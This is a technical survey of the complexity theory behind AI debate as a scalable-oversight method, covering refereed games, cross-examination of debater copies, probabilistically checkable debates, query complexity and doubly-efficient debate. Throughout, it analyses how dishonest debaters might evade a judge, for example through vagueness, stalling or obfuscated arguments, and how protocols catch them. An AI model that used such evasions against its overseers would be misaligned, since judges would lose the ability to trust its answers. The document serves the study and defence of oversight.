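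The judge can identify the rightful winner even without knowing who sent each message. Suppose ten lawyers submit unsigned moves and nine are cheating. A cheater might back the winning side and then play it badly, and if the judge followed every suggested move, the number of games could grow tenfold each turn. Instead, the judge keeps a table of at most ten rows and ten columns, with a game position in each cell. Each lawyer picks a column and makes a move in every position in it, and the results become one row of the next table. As long as one lawyer plays truthfully, some full row or column always contains only positions that the rightful winner can still win.

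What the judge can decide depends on which lawyer hears the other before speaking. If the cheater hears each of the truthful lawyer's messages before speaking, the judge can't decide anything outside PSPACE, even with secret coin tosses. If the truthful lawyer always speaks second, the judge can decide any question. The judge asks each lawyer for one bit and answers "yes" if the bits differ. The truthful lawyer hears the cheater's bit and then chooses the bit that gives the correct answer.

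A judge who doesn't know which lawyer is truthful can't arrange this order, but can question each one privately so that neither hears the other. Feige and colleagues left open whether private questioning would let the judge decide problems outside PSPACE.

### Why a game of hidden information is harder to solve

Suppose Alice hides a coin in her left or right hand and Bob guesses which. He loses if he guesses wrong. If he finds the coin in her right hand, he wins. If he finds it in her left hand, the referee tosses another coin, and Bob wins half the time.

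The memory-saving search that keeps open debates within PSPACE would evaluate each hiding place separately. Bob's best guess wins half the time if the coin is on the left and every time if it is on the right, so the search would return left as Alice's best choice and one half as Bob's chance of winning.

This is wrong, because Bob doesn't know where the coin is. If Alice hides it on the left two-thirds of the time, he wins only one-third of the time, whichever hand he picks. He can guarantee that much by guessing left two-thirds of the time. A program that solves the game has to consider both hiding places together, since Bob must follow the same plan in both. It can't solve one, save the result and erase the rest of its work.

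Both players also need to randomize their moves. When both players can see every move, randomizing doesn't help, because each has a best strategy without it, as Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) note in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*.

Trying every strategy would take too long. If the referee sends Bob a private 100-bit question and he answers yes or no, a complete strategy lists 2^100 answers, and there are 2^(2^100) such lists. *Toward a general theory of quantum games* credits Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo with reducing this to exponential time. If the players remember everything they have seen and done, a program can represent a player's strategy by the probability that the player makes each possible sequence of moves. There are only exponentially many sequences, and the best probabilities solve a system of linear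 inequalities of about that size.

### What private questions and poor memory add

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, asked how the power of these games changes with what the players know and remember. The referee passes all the messages and decides how much each player learns about the other's moves. Here Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no":

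| What the players know | Problems the referee can decide |
|---|---|
| Each sees every move | PSPACE |
| Each answers one private question | PSPACE |
| Each answers polynomially many private questions and remembers them all | EXP |
| Alice forgets and Bob remembers | NEXP |
| Bob forgets and Alice remembers | co-NEXP |

The class co-NEXP mirrors NEXP, with exponentially long witnesses for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers.

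*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) explains that the EXP result was proved in two steps. Feigenbaum, Koller and Peter Shor first proved it for games in which Alice wins at least half the time when the answer is "yes" and less than half the time when it is "no". A referee for such a game is of little practical use, because it could take an enormous number of games to tell a 50% win rate from one slightly below it. Feige and Joe Kilian then proved the result for games in which the player with the true side wins at least two-thirds of the time. They also proved that the class is PSPACE when the referee asks each player a single private question.

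According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian's EXP proof uses the arithmetic behind the sum-check protocol. That arithmetic needs values that a black box can't supply, so their proof doesn't directly apply to a judge whose verdicts nobody can write as a formula.

Feige and Kilian's one-round game has two turns, in which the referee asks a question and then each player replies. If the players each send one message without being asked a question, the game is probably much weaker. According to *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (2020), it can decide only problems solvable by a fast randomised program that has an oracle for NP and never gives a wrong answer. *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* (2010) lists the exact class as unknown for fixed numbers of turns above two.

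A forgetful player can prove more than one with a good memory because it cannot shape each answer to fit its earlier ones. It has to answer each question the same way whatever came before, so its answers behave like entries in a fixed table. The table can be exponentially long, as the witness for a NEXP problem may be, and the referee can look up any entry by asking for it.

### Cooperating provers in separate rooms

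Two provers who cooperate can also act as a fixed table if the verifier keeps them apart. They can agree on a strategy beforehand, but during questioning neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. As Natarajan and Wright (2019) recount in *NEEXP ⊆ MIP∗*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that such provers can prove exactly the problems in NEXP. This result is written MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for multi-prover interactive proofs.

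The verifier might ask one prover 100 questions, then pick one of them at random and ask the second prover the same question. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so its possible answers form a table with one entry per question. If the first prover departs from this table even once, perhaps to fit an earlier answer, the verifier finds the mismatch with probability at least 1/100. A pair that tried this in each of 1,000 repetitions would escape every time with probability at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The verifier can therefore treat the answers as entries in one huge witness, and it uses arithmetic like that of the sum-check protocol to test the whole witness with few questions.

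Provers may also share entangled particles. Measurements of these particles are correlated even when the provers are far apart, but the provers can't use them to send messages. Entanglement might help cheating provers match their answers, but it might also help honest provers prove more, and for years nobody knew which effect was stronger. In 2019 Natarajan and Wright proved that a verifier can use entangled provers to decide every problem in NEEXP, whose witnesses may be doubly exponentially long.

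In 2020 Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved that entangled provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of "yes" answers to exactly the problems in RE, a result written MIP* = RE. RE contains every problem for which some program eventually confirms each "yes" answer, though it may run forever when the answer is "no". For example, entangled provers can convince the verifier that a program will eventually halt, however long the program takes.

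Competing provers gain nothing from entanglement, because in a zero-sum game whatever helps one player hurts the other. "Toward a general theory of quantum games" proves that refereed games still decide exactly the problems in EXP when the referee and the players exchange quantum messages.

### Questioning a copy of a debater

Cross-examination grew out of debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates held at OpenAI in 2019 about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by being vague.

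One of them argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the trick to the judge.

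Barnes and colleagues solve this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which step the questioner plans to attack. If it says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies choose different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater quotes.

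The same trick can occur in a debate about counting primes. Suppose Bob claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. He says three are at most 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". The two could be 5 and 7, but then he has counted 5 twice. A copy of Bob has to say whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the ranges overlap, and if it doesn't, his count of two is false.

Papers on debate use "cross-examination" in different ways. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a debater erases its opponent's memory of the debate, asks it whether some statement is true, and brings the answer back into the debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines cross-examination as letting the debaters and the judge question independent copies that can't communicate, but also uses the word for error-pointing, in which one debater writes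 out a whole computation and the other names a faulty step. Here, cross-examination means only the questioning of copies.

### Checking a table that nobody can write down

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The proof uses a formula too large to write out, for example one with 2^100 conditions, each involving up to three of 2^100 variables. A small circuit describes the formula by taking the number of a condition and outputting the variables involved and the values that would satisfy it. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition is called succinct satisfiability, and it is NEXP-complete.

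In an open debate, Alice can't write down an assignment of 2^100 values. If Bob instead names a condition and Alice then gives values for its three variables, she can always pick values that satisfy it. With cross-examination, the debate works like this:

1. Alice claims that a satisfying assignment exists.
2. Bob names the number of a condition that he says her assignment breaks.
3. The judge runs the circuit on that number to find the condition.
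4. The judge asks fresh copies of Alice, made right after step 1, for the values of the variables. Each copy hears about only one variable.
5. Alice wins if the values satisfy the condition.

Here is a small formula that no assignment satisfies:

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y)

Suppose Alice has x = 1 and y = 0 in mind, and Bob names the third condition, "not x or y". If Alice knew which condition Bob had named, she could say that x is 0 and win. But a copy of Alice that hears only "What is x?" doesn't know, so it answers 1. Another copy answers that y is 0, and the condition fails.

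The copies could try answering at random. If each tossed a fair coin, any condition in this formula would hold three-quarters of the time. The judge can counter this by asking 20 copies for the value of each variable and ruling against Alice if any two give different values for the same variable.

This works because the copies' more likely answers for each variable together make up an assignment. If the formula can't be satisfied, that assignment breaks some condition, and Bob names it. Alice then wins only if, for at least one variable in that condition, all 20 copies give the less likely answer. The probability of this is at most 1 in 2^20 for each variable, so with three variables she wins less than once in 300,000 debates.

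If a satisfying assignment exists, Alice picks one before the questions start, so her copies always agree and every condition Bob could name holds. The judge therefore gets the right answer by asking at most 60 short questions about an assignment with 2^100 entries.

If the debaters swap sides, the same method decides every problem in co-NEXP, so NEXP is not an upper limit unless NEXP equals co-NEXP. The proof also relativises, because the judge can still check a condition if the circuit includes oracle queries.

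Cross-examination also shortens the earlier debate in which Alice traced one memory cell back through about 2^100 steps. Bob can now name a step and a cell at which her record breaks the rules of the computation. The judge asks fresh copies of Alice what that cell held, and what it and its two neighbours held one step earlier.

### What the proof assumes

Bob has to know which condition Alice's assignment breaks, and unlimited computing power doesn't guarantee that he will. Suppose Alice's copies secretly shared an assignment picked at random from a huge number, each breaking a single, different condition. For some formulas, Bob could not find the broken condition with polynomially many questions. Barnes and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the debaters are copies of each other and that each knows everything the other knows. Bob can then predict how often Alice's copies will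 give each answer.

But a debater without secrets may have trouble settling on a strategy, because its copies have to agree while surprising the opponent. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Teammates can't coordinate in secret, and a team loses if its members play different moves. If both members always play rock, the other team plays paper. If they choose at random, they usually fail to match. One team therefore always has a reason to change its strategy, so Barnes and colleagues think the game has no equilibrium. They worry that training could become unstable for the same reason.

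The formula game largely avoids this problem, because one side can almost guarantee a win. That may not be true of a debate about physics before a fallible judge.

People can't copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues suggested substitutes. In one, which they had not yet tested, each side has two members, and one from each side leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob's answer depends on what has happened since he made a claim, his absent partner reads the debate up to that claim and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the rest and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the whole debate, and a blind guess is right half the time, so a losing team has a reason to challenge at random.

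### What each class requires

The earlier argument that a single prover can't handle every black box also applies to two cooperating provers. If results must relativise, as Irving and Marshall propose, the requirements for each class change:

| Class | If proofs may use a formula | If proofs must work with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two cooperating provers who can't communicate | Two competing provers, with cross-examination |
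| RE | Two cooperating provers who share entangled particles | Two competing provers who can pass pointers, or short references, to text of any length |

The proofs in the middle column protect the verifier even if every prover is lying. In the right-hand column, the judge relies on optimal play by debaters with opposite goals. Cross-examination also requires that no copy can find out what another copy said. The last row has little practical relevance because no real computer holds text of unlimited length.

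### Delegating a computation to two servers

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum applied refereed games to cloud computing in 2011. In refereed delegation, a client with a weak computer sends the same program to two servers. If they return the same answer, the client accepts it. If they disagree, the client finds the first step where their computations differ and checks that step.

Suppose the program runs for about a trillion (2^40) steps. The client asks each server for a cryptographic fingerprint of the program's memory at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the servers first differ after that point, and otherwise they first differ at or before it. The client repeats this on the half that contains the first difference, and after about 40 comparisons it has found a step before which the servers agree and after which they don't. One server then reveals the few pieces of memory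 that this step uses, with a short proof that they come from the memory whose fingerprint both servers accepted. The client runs the step and can tell which server is wrong.

This resembles the halving debate about a long simulation, except that both servers report on the midpoint, so the client can choose the half instead of relying on Bob to pick the right one. The fingerprints also let the client handle a memory too large to read, as long as a cheating server can't find two different memories with the same fingerprint.

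Canetti and colleagues assume that at least one server is honest, although the client doesn't know which. The other may do anything. An honest server only needs to run the program and be able to reproduce its memory at earlier steps, which ordinary computers can do. The original debate theorem instead assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. This avoids the need to find an honest system, but training must produce debaters that play well enough for honesty to win.

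Neither refereed delegation nor debate protects against two systems that give the same wrong answer. In refereed delegation, the client accepts the answer without checking any steps. In debate, each debater has an incentive to expose the other's error, but the judge learns of the error only if one of them exposes it.

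## How much of a debate must the judge read?

In the debates described so far, the judge reads the whole transcript. Even a transcript of polynomial length may be more than a person could read. But if the debaters write in the right format, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading only a small, fixed number of bits. Condon and colleagues announced this theorem in 1993 and published it in a journal in 1995.

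### The busy voter

They introduce the problem with two election candidates and a voter who is too busy to hear more than a few moments of their debate. If the candidates agree on the right format, the voter can listen to a few randomly chosen sound bites and be almost certain who won.

In a probabilistically checkable debate, Alice and Bob write messages in turn, as before. The judge is a polynomial-time program that reads the whole question and tosses coins to choose which bits of the transcript to read. Condon and colleagues proved that PSPACE is exactly the class of problems that such a judge can decide by tossing O(log n) coins and reading O(1) bits of the transcript. The length of the question is n, O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n, and O(1) means a number that doesn't grow with n. In base 2, log n is about 20 when n is a million.

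If the true answer is "yes", Alice can always win. If it is "no", Bob can keep the probability that the judge wrongly rules for Alice to at most one half. As in an interactive proof, the judge can make this probability as small as we like by repeating the test with new coin tosses, while still reading only a fixed number of bits.

The judge needs the coins because without them it would read the same few bits in every debate about a given question, and the rest of the transcript would have no effect on the verdict. Condon and colleagues note that such a judge can decide only problems in P. A judge without coins that read a few whole messages instead of a few bits could decide exactly the problems in the polynomial hierarchy.

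### Making a few bits enough

In the quantified-formula game, a judge who reads four messages would normally learn the values of only four variables. Condon and colleagues therefore have each message set out all of the debater's choices so far, including a reply to every line of play the opponent has raised. Alice's and Bob's last messages then have exactly one line of play in common. If that line sets every variable, the judge evaluates the formula and names the winner.

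If the line is incomplete, one of the debaters has been stalling, perhaps by changing earlier choices or misreporting the opponent's. The judge then picks a random earlier point in the debate and reads the messages that Bob and Alice wrote there. It checks that each debater's last message still contains what that debater wrote earlier, and that Alice replied to Bob's latest move.

The debate has many more messages than the formula has variables, so a debater who wants to stall must do so repeatedly. Suppose the formula has 100 variables and the debate has 20,003 messages. The judge chooses among 10,000 points, and a dishonest Alice can pass the check at no more than 99 of them. She therefore escapes detection with probability below 1%, although the judge reads only four messages.

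Those messages are still long. To let the judge read only a few bits of them, the debaters write in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different messages differ in many places. A simple code of this kind lists, for every selection of the message's bits, whether the selection contains an odd number of 1s:

| Selected bits | None | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd, 3rd | 1st | 1st, 3rd | 1st, 2nd | All |
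|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code for 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two messages differ in one bit, but their codes differ in four places out of eight. The codes of any two different messages differ in exactly half the places, so looking at one random place reveals the difference half the time. But a 100-bit message would need a code of 2^100 bits. Condon and colleagues avoid this by first turning each message into a list of values of a polynomial, much as in the sum-check protocol. They then apply the code only to these short values, which keeps the total length polynomial.

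Alice then writes one extra message. For every possible result of the judge's coin tosses, it contains a proof that the judge would rule for her after reading the messages those tosses select. O(log n) tosses have only polynomially many results, so the proofs fit in a message of polynomial length.

The proofs use the format of the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem. By this theorem, a prover can rewrite the witness for any NP problem so that a verifier can check it by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The judge tosses its coins, finds the proof that matches the result, and reads a few bits of that proof and of the messages it describes. Garbling his messages doesn't help Bob, because Alice wins if she proves that one of them isn't close to any correctly coded message.

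### Shorter debates and weaker judges

This repetition makes the debate much longer. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, estimates that the basic approach leads to at least cubic growth, so a formula with a million symbols would become a problem of size at least 10^18. His method avoids the repetition by using codes designed for conversations. Schulman had shown that two people can hold any conversation over a noisy line by talking only a constant factor longer, even if an adversary corrupts one bit in every 240.

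Drucker has Alice and Bob encode their messages using a later code of this type, by Braverman and Rao. If Alice's claim is false, Bob can then force a transcript that differs from every transcript that would win for her in a fixed fraction of its places, and a judge who samples a few bits is likely to notice the difference. A short extra debate settles any dispute about whether a debater has followed the code.

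The length of the new transcript exceeds the size of the circuit that an ordinary judge would use to read the original debate by only a polylogarithmic factor. For quantified formulas, that circuit is about as large as the formula itself.

The theorem also implies that approximating the outcome of a game can be as hard as finding it exactly. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns setting the variables of a formula, and Alice wants as many of its conditions as possible to hold. Deciding whether she can satisfy them all is PSPACE-complete. Condon and colleagues showed that it is just as hard to tell formulas where she can do so from those where Bob can always break some fixed fraction of the conditions.

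A judge may have limited memory instead of limited reading time. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) shows that a judge that reads the debate from start to finish, with only a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses, can decide every problem in P with as small a chance of error as we like. Alice reports the symbols under several reading heads as they move over the question. The judge secretly follows one head and rules against her if she misreports its symbols.

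### Reading less when there is an oracle

Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, found that the theorem about reading only a few bits doesn't relativise. The earlier result that debate reaches PSPACE with any oracle depends on the judge reading the whole transcript. If the judge may read at most n^k bits of it, for some fixed k, then with a random oracle there are, with probability one, NP problems that the judge can't decide.

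Suppose the question is whether the oracle answers "yes" to any string of 1,000 bits. Alice could write out such a string, but a judge who may read only 100 bits of the debate can't read all of it. Those 100 bits can lead the judge to at most 2^100 different sets of questions for the oracle. If each set contains a million questions, together they cover at most about 10^36 of the roughly 10^301 possible strings, so the judge will almost certainly be unable to ask about Alice's string.

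### Error-pointing

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced Debate Query Complexity as a measure of how much human attention a debate needs. It is the smallest number of bits, counting both the question and the transcript, that a judge must read to decide the question correctly when the honest debater plays optimally. The judge uses no randomness and may choose each bit after seeing the ones before it.

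The main technique is error-pointing, which the paper calls cross-examination. Suppose the question is whether the circuit "(a and b) or (a and c)" outputs 1 when a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0. It outputs 0, but Alice claims that it outputs 1. She has to write down a value for every gate:

| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | a and c | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | gate 1 or gate 2 | 0 | 1 |

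Bob writes the number 2. The judge reads his number, then Alice's value for gate 2, then a and c. Since "1 and 0" is 0, Alice's value is wrong and Bob wins.

Alice can't avoid this by putting the error somewhere else. If her value for the last gate is false, there is an earliest gate with a false value. The inputs to that gate are all correct, so its value breaks the gate's rule, and Bob can point to it. If she gives every gate its true value, she admits that the output is 0. If her claim is true, she can write the true values and Bob will have no error to point to.

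For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads log m + 3 bits: log m to learn which gate Bob means, one for Alice's value, and two for the gate's inputs. In the example, the judge reads five bits to settle a question about three bits, which saves nothing, but for a circuit with a million gates the judge reads only 23. As in the debate about primes, a lie succeeds if Bob fails to point to it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also adapt a game that Karchmer and Wigderson invented to study circuits. Alice and Bob play a Hintikka game on a circuit made of "and" and "or" gates, starting at the output and working backward. Alice picks an input at each "or" gate and Bob at each "and" gate, until they reach a bit of the question. The judge reads that bit and one bit for each layer of the circuit.

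| Circuit | Error-pointing | Working backward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,023 "and" gates in 10 layers, testing whether 1,024 bits are all 1 | 13 bits | 11 bits |
| About a million gates in 1,024 layers | 23 bits | 1,025 bits |

### PSPACE/poly

Error-pointing also works on the judge's own reasoning. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate about a PSPACE problem. A polynomial-time judge would normally read the transcript, but for questions of a given length, a polynomial-size circuit can do that judge's work. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The real judge checks only that gate. If the circuit has n^c gates, the judge reads about c log n + 3 bits, so O(log n) bits are enough for every problem in PSPACE.

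Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, with a slight change to the class. The judge always reads the same position first. The second position depends on the value of the first bit, so there are at most two possibilities for it, at most four for the third, and so on. A judge who reads k bits can therefore reach at most 2^k − 1 different positions. If k is a log n for some fixed a, that is fewer than n^a positions.

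The debaters can skip any round the judge would never look at, because the honest debater can imagine some reply from the opponent and continue from there. This leaves a debate of polynomial length. A polynomial-size table can describe everything the judge does by listing which bit to read next after each sequence of values already read.

The definition allows a different table for each question length, even if no program could compute the tables. Complexity theorists call this kind of help "advice", a string of polynomial length that is the same for every question of a given length. PSPACE/poly is the class of problems that a program with polynomial memory can solve given the right advice, and these are exactly the problems with Debate Query Complexity O(log n).

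The class contains some problems that no program can solve without advice. For example, suppose the answer to every n-bit question is "yes" if program number n eventually halts, and "no" otherwise. One bit of advice for each length is enough to solve the problem, but no program can work out that bit for every n.

### Why the bound is log n and not a constant

If the answer can depend on any of the n bits in the question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, though not all in the same debate. A judge who reads k bits per debate can reach at most 2^k − 1 places across all debates, so k must be more than log n. To decide whether 1,024 bits are all 1, the judge must therefore read at least 11 bits, so the backward game reads as few as possible.

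Letting the judge toss coins would hardly reduce how much it must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time must still be able to read at least log n − 3 bits. A single comma can determine whether a contract is fair, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

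Suppose two contracts differ by one comma, which makes one fair and the other unfair. Alice argues that the contract is fair, using her best strategy for the fair version, and Bob argues that it is unfair, using his best strategy for the unfair version. Their transcript could come from a debate about either contract, with Alice playing honestly if the contract is fair and Bob playing honestly if it is unfair. A judge who doesn't look at the comma therefore can't tell the contracts apart, and a judge who reads too few bits can't reach most of the places where such a comma might be.

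This doesn't contradict the theorem by Condon and colleagues, because they count only the bits the judge reads from the debate. Their judge also reads the whole question, so it would see the comma before the debate started.

| | Probabilistically checkable debate | Debate Query Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | Free | One query per bit |
| Coin tosses | O(log n) | None |
| How the judge knows where to look | Coin tosses | Bob's message |
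| Bits that count | O(1) | O(log n) |

The judge's coin tosses, like the number Bob writes, determine which place to read. Choosing one of a million places takes about 20 bits, whether they come from coins or from a debater. Even if reading the question doesn't count toward the limit, a judge with no coins who reads a fixed number of bits of the debate can decide only problems in P. If the question is a long contract, reading all of it may be the work that debate should save the judge.

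### Are 20 queries enough for a million bits?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided". But 20 is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on all of its bits. Their method takes log m + 3 queries, where m is the number of gates in the judging circuit:

| Size of the judging circuit | Gates for a million-bit question | Queries |
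|---|---|---|
| n | 10^6 | 23 |
| n² | 10^12 | 43 |
| n³ | 10^18 | 63 |

Drucker's figures suggest which row of the table applies. Quantified formulas have judging circuits of roughly linear size, so debates about them need about 23 queries. A problem that takes S bits of memory has a judging circuit with about S² gates, so if S equals the question's length n, the debate needs about 43 queries, plus a few for smaller factors omitted here. The number of queries doesn't depend on how long the problem would take to solve without debaters, which could be exponential, but each extra power of n in the size of the judging circuit adds 20 queries.

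### The link to unproved circuit bounds

No one has proved that any problem in NP needs many more queries than the minimum, because a proof would also settle a hard question about circuits. Error-pointing turns a small circuit into a debate with few queries, so a problem that needs many queries can't have a small circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that an NP problem needing at least log n + 6 queries would need circuits with at least 8n gates.

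The best lower bounds for specific problems are well below this. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) gives about 5n for circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates. For circuits that may use any two-input gate, Yianni and Allahyar report in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) that Mishra and Santhanam raised the best bound from 3.1n to nearly 4n, for a problem in P. Bounds that grow faster than n exist for much larger classes. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) lists one of order n√(log n) for E^NP, the problems solvable in exponential time with an oracle for NP.

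The figure of 8n ignores rounding. Bob has to write a whole number of bits, so if n is a power of two, a lower bound of log n + 6 queries would only show that the circuits need more than 4n gates, which barely beats the best known lower bound for circuits that can use any two-input gate. Showing that they need more than 8n gates would require a lower bound of log n + 7 queries.

Either way, nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs more than a handful of queries above the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the connection might also help prove lower bounds on circuits. Debate Query Complexity counts only the bits the judge reads and ignores how much computing it does, so lower bounds on it may be easier to prove than lower bounds on circuits.

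### What a query means for a person

Twenty-three bits are less than three characters of ordinary text. A person who read them would learn the number of a gate and three values, each 0 or 1, and would then check a step of logic that any computer could check. They would also need to know which gate the number refers to and how that gate is connected to the others.

Debates need people for steps that no one can write as a logical rule. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the research behind "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate", gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the relevant studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, and combine the results of the rest. Alice carries out the plan and writes down each step, including her prediction of what an expert would say about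 each study. Bob points to one step, and the judge consults a person about that step at most once.

Here a query is one question put to human judgment, not one bit, so the debate needs only one query however many studies there are. But to answer the question, the expert may have to read a whole study, and a study of 30,000 characters is about 240,000 bits. With error-pointing, the judge has to read Bob's number, Alice's predicted answer, and the full text of the question to the expert. Russell and Sundaram's result suggests that in general no encoding can spare the judge from reading the question, because the judge can't consult an oracle without knowing what to ask. "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" therefore counts the number of human judgments separately from the length of each one.

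The proof that O(log n) bits are enough for PSPACE also requires Alice to write out the judge's circuit, which she can't do if the judge is a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' open problems include judges whose workings the debaters can't inspect and questions that depend on human values. They also leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

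The debaters could shorten each human judgment by dividing the work into smaller steps. Bob could ask whether the students knew which of them had received caffeine, rather than whether the study is flawed. This works only if Alice can write an argument in which a person can check every step. According to the post, such an argument may be far longer than the reasoning the AI system used to reach its answer. If the system needed a million steps and the argument people can check needed the cube of that number, Alice would have to write 10^18 steps before Bob could point to one.

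## What can debate decide when the debaters have limited computing power?

The PSPACE theorem guarantees that the honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that any real system can find it. In a halving debate about a program that runs for 2^100 steps, an honest Alice has to state the contents of the program's memory at the midpoint. In general, the only known way to get these contents is to run the program for 2^99 steps. A dishonest Alice can quickly make up false contents, and Bob may need 2^99 steps to find out that they are false. The theorem doesn't cover debates in which neither side can do this much computation, which is more than any trained AI system can do.

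### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's computing power but not the dishonest debater's. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge does far less. The judge must rule for Alice more than half the time if the right answer is "yes", whatever Bob does, and less than half the time if it is "no", whatever Alice does. The gap between the two probabilities must not shrink as the questions get longer.

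As before, an oracle represents human judgment. When a debater consults it, this stands for predicting, based on training, what a person would say. Only the judge's questions to the oracle stand for asking a person, so only they count as human effort.

Suppose a computation takes T steps, some of which ask for a human judgment, as in the review of caffeine studies. If people always give the same answer to the same question, both halving and error-pointing are doubly efficient. In the table, S is the memory the computation uses, l is the length of a question to a person, and the amounts of work leave out constant factors.

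| | Halving | Error-pointing |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice writes | The memory at each midpoint | Every step |
| Honest debater's work | T log T | T log T |
| Judge's work | S log T | l log T |
| Questions put to people | At most one | At most one |

For a computation of a million steps, log T is about 20. An honest Bob can find any error in the record by repeating the computation, which takes only T steps, so the dishonest debater's extra computing power does not help.

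Limiting the honest debaters to polynomial time also limits what debate can decide. A single polynomial-time program with the same oracle could play both sides honestly, run the judge and get the verdict. Debates of this kind can therefore decide only what such a program could decide alone, and they can't reach all of PSPACE unless P equals PSPACE. They do save human effort, because the program might need people to answer T questions, while the judge needs at most one answer.

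### Steps that depend on chance

People disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so a better model gives each answer a probability. This brings back the problem of random simulations. When Alice claimed that 1,024 coin tosses had all come up heads, Bob had no false step to point to. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras solve this by making Alice commit to probabilities and taking the tosses out of her hands. Each step goes like this:

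1. Alice states the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. A fresh copy of each debater names a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
4. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the answer is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
5. Bob may stop the debate and dispute her probability.

If Alice gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 and the copies name 0.6 and 0.9, the sum is 1.5. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.5, which is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes". The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can control it. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge asks many people that one question and compares the share who say "yes" with Alice's figure. If Bob never objects, the last step determines the verdict.

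Small errors can still add up. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, people approve each one with probability 99.8%, and the contract passes only if they approve them all. It should pass about 14% of the time. If Alice puts every probability at 100%, her figures imply that it always passes, though each is off by only 0.2 percentage points. If Bob disputes one of these figures and the judge asks 100 people about that passage, there is an 82% chance that all of them approve it.

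To rule out such cases, the theorem has a *Lipschitz condition*. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of human answers by a small amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. K depends on how the computation combines the answers:

| What the computation does with 1,000 human answers | K |
|---|---|
| Returns one of them, picked at random | 1 |
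| Takes the majority when opinion is evenly split | About 25 |
| Requires every answer to be "yes" when each almost certainly is | About 1,000 |

The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², and the honest debater's work grows with K²T log T. Debate therefore saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T, a condition the contract is far from meeting.

Under the Lipschitz condition, Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time if the answer is "yes" and at most 2/5 of the time if it is "no". Taking the majority verdict of 101 debates reduces the chance of error to about 2%. The number of human answers doesn't grow with T, but with the constants in the proof and K = 1, the judge still collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question, enough to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also comes with a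 computer-checked version of the proof, which uses different constants.

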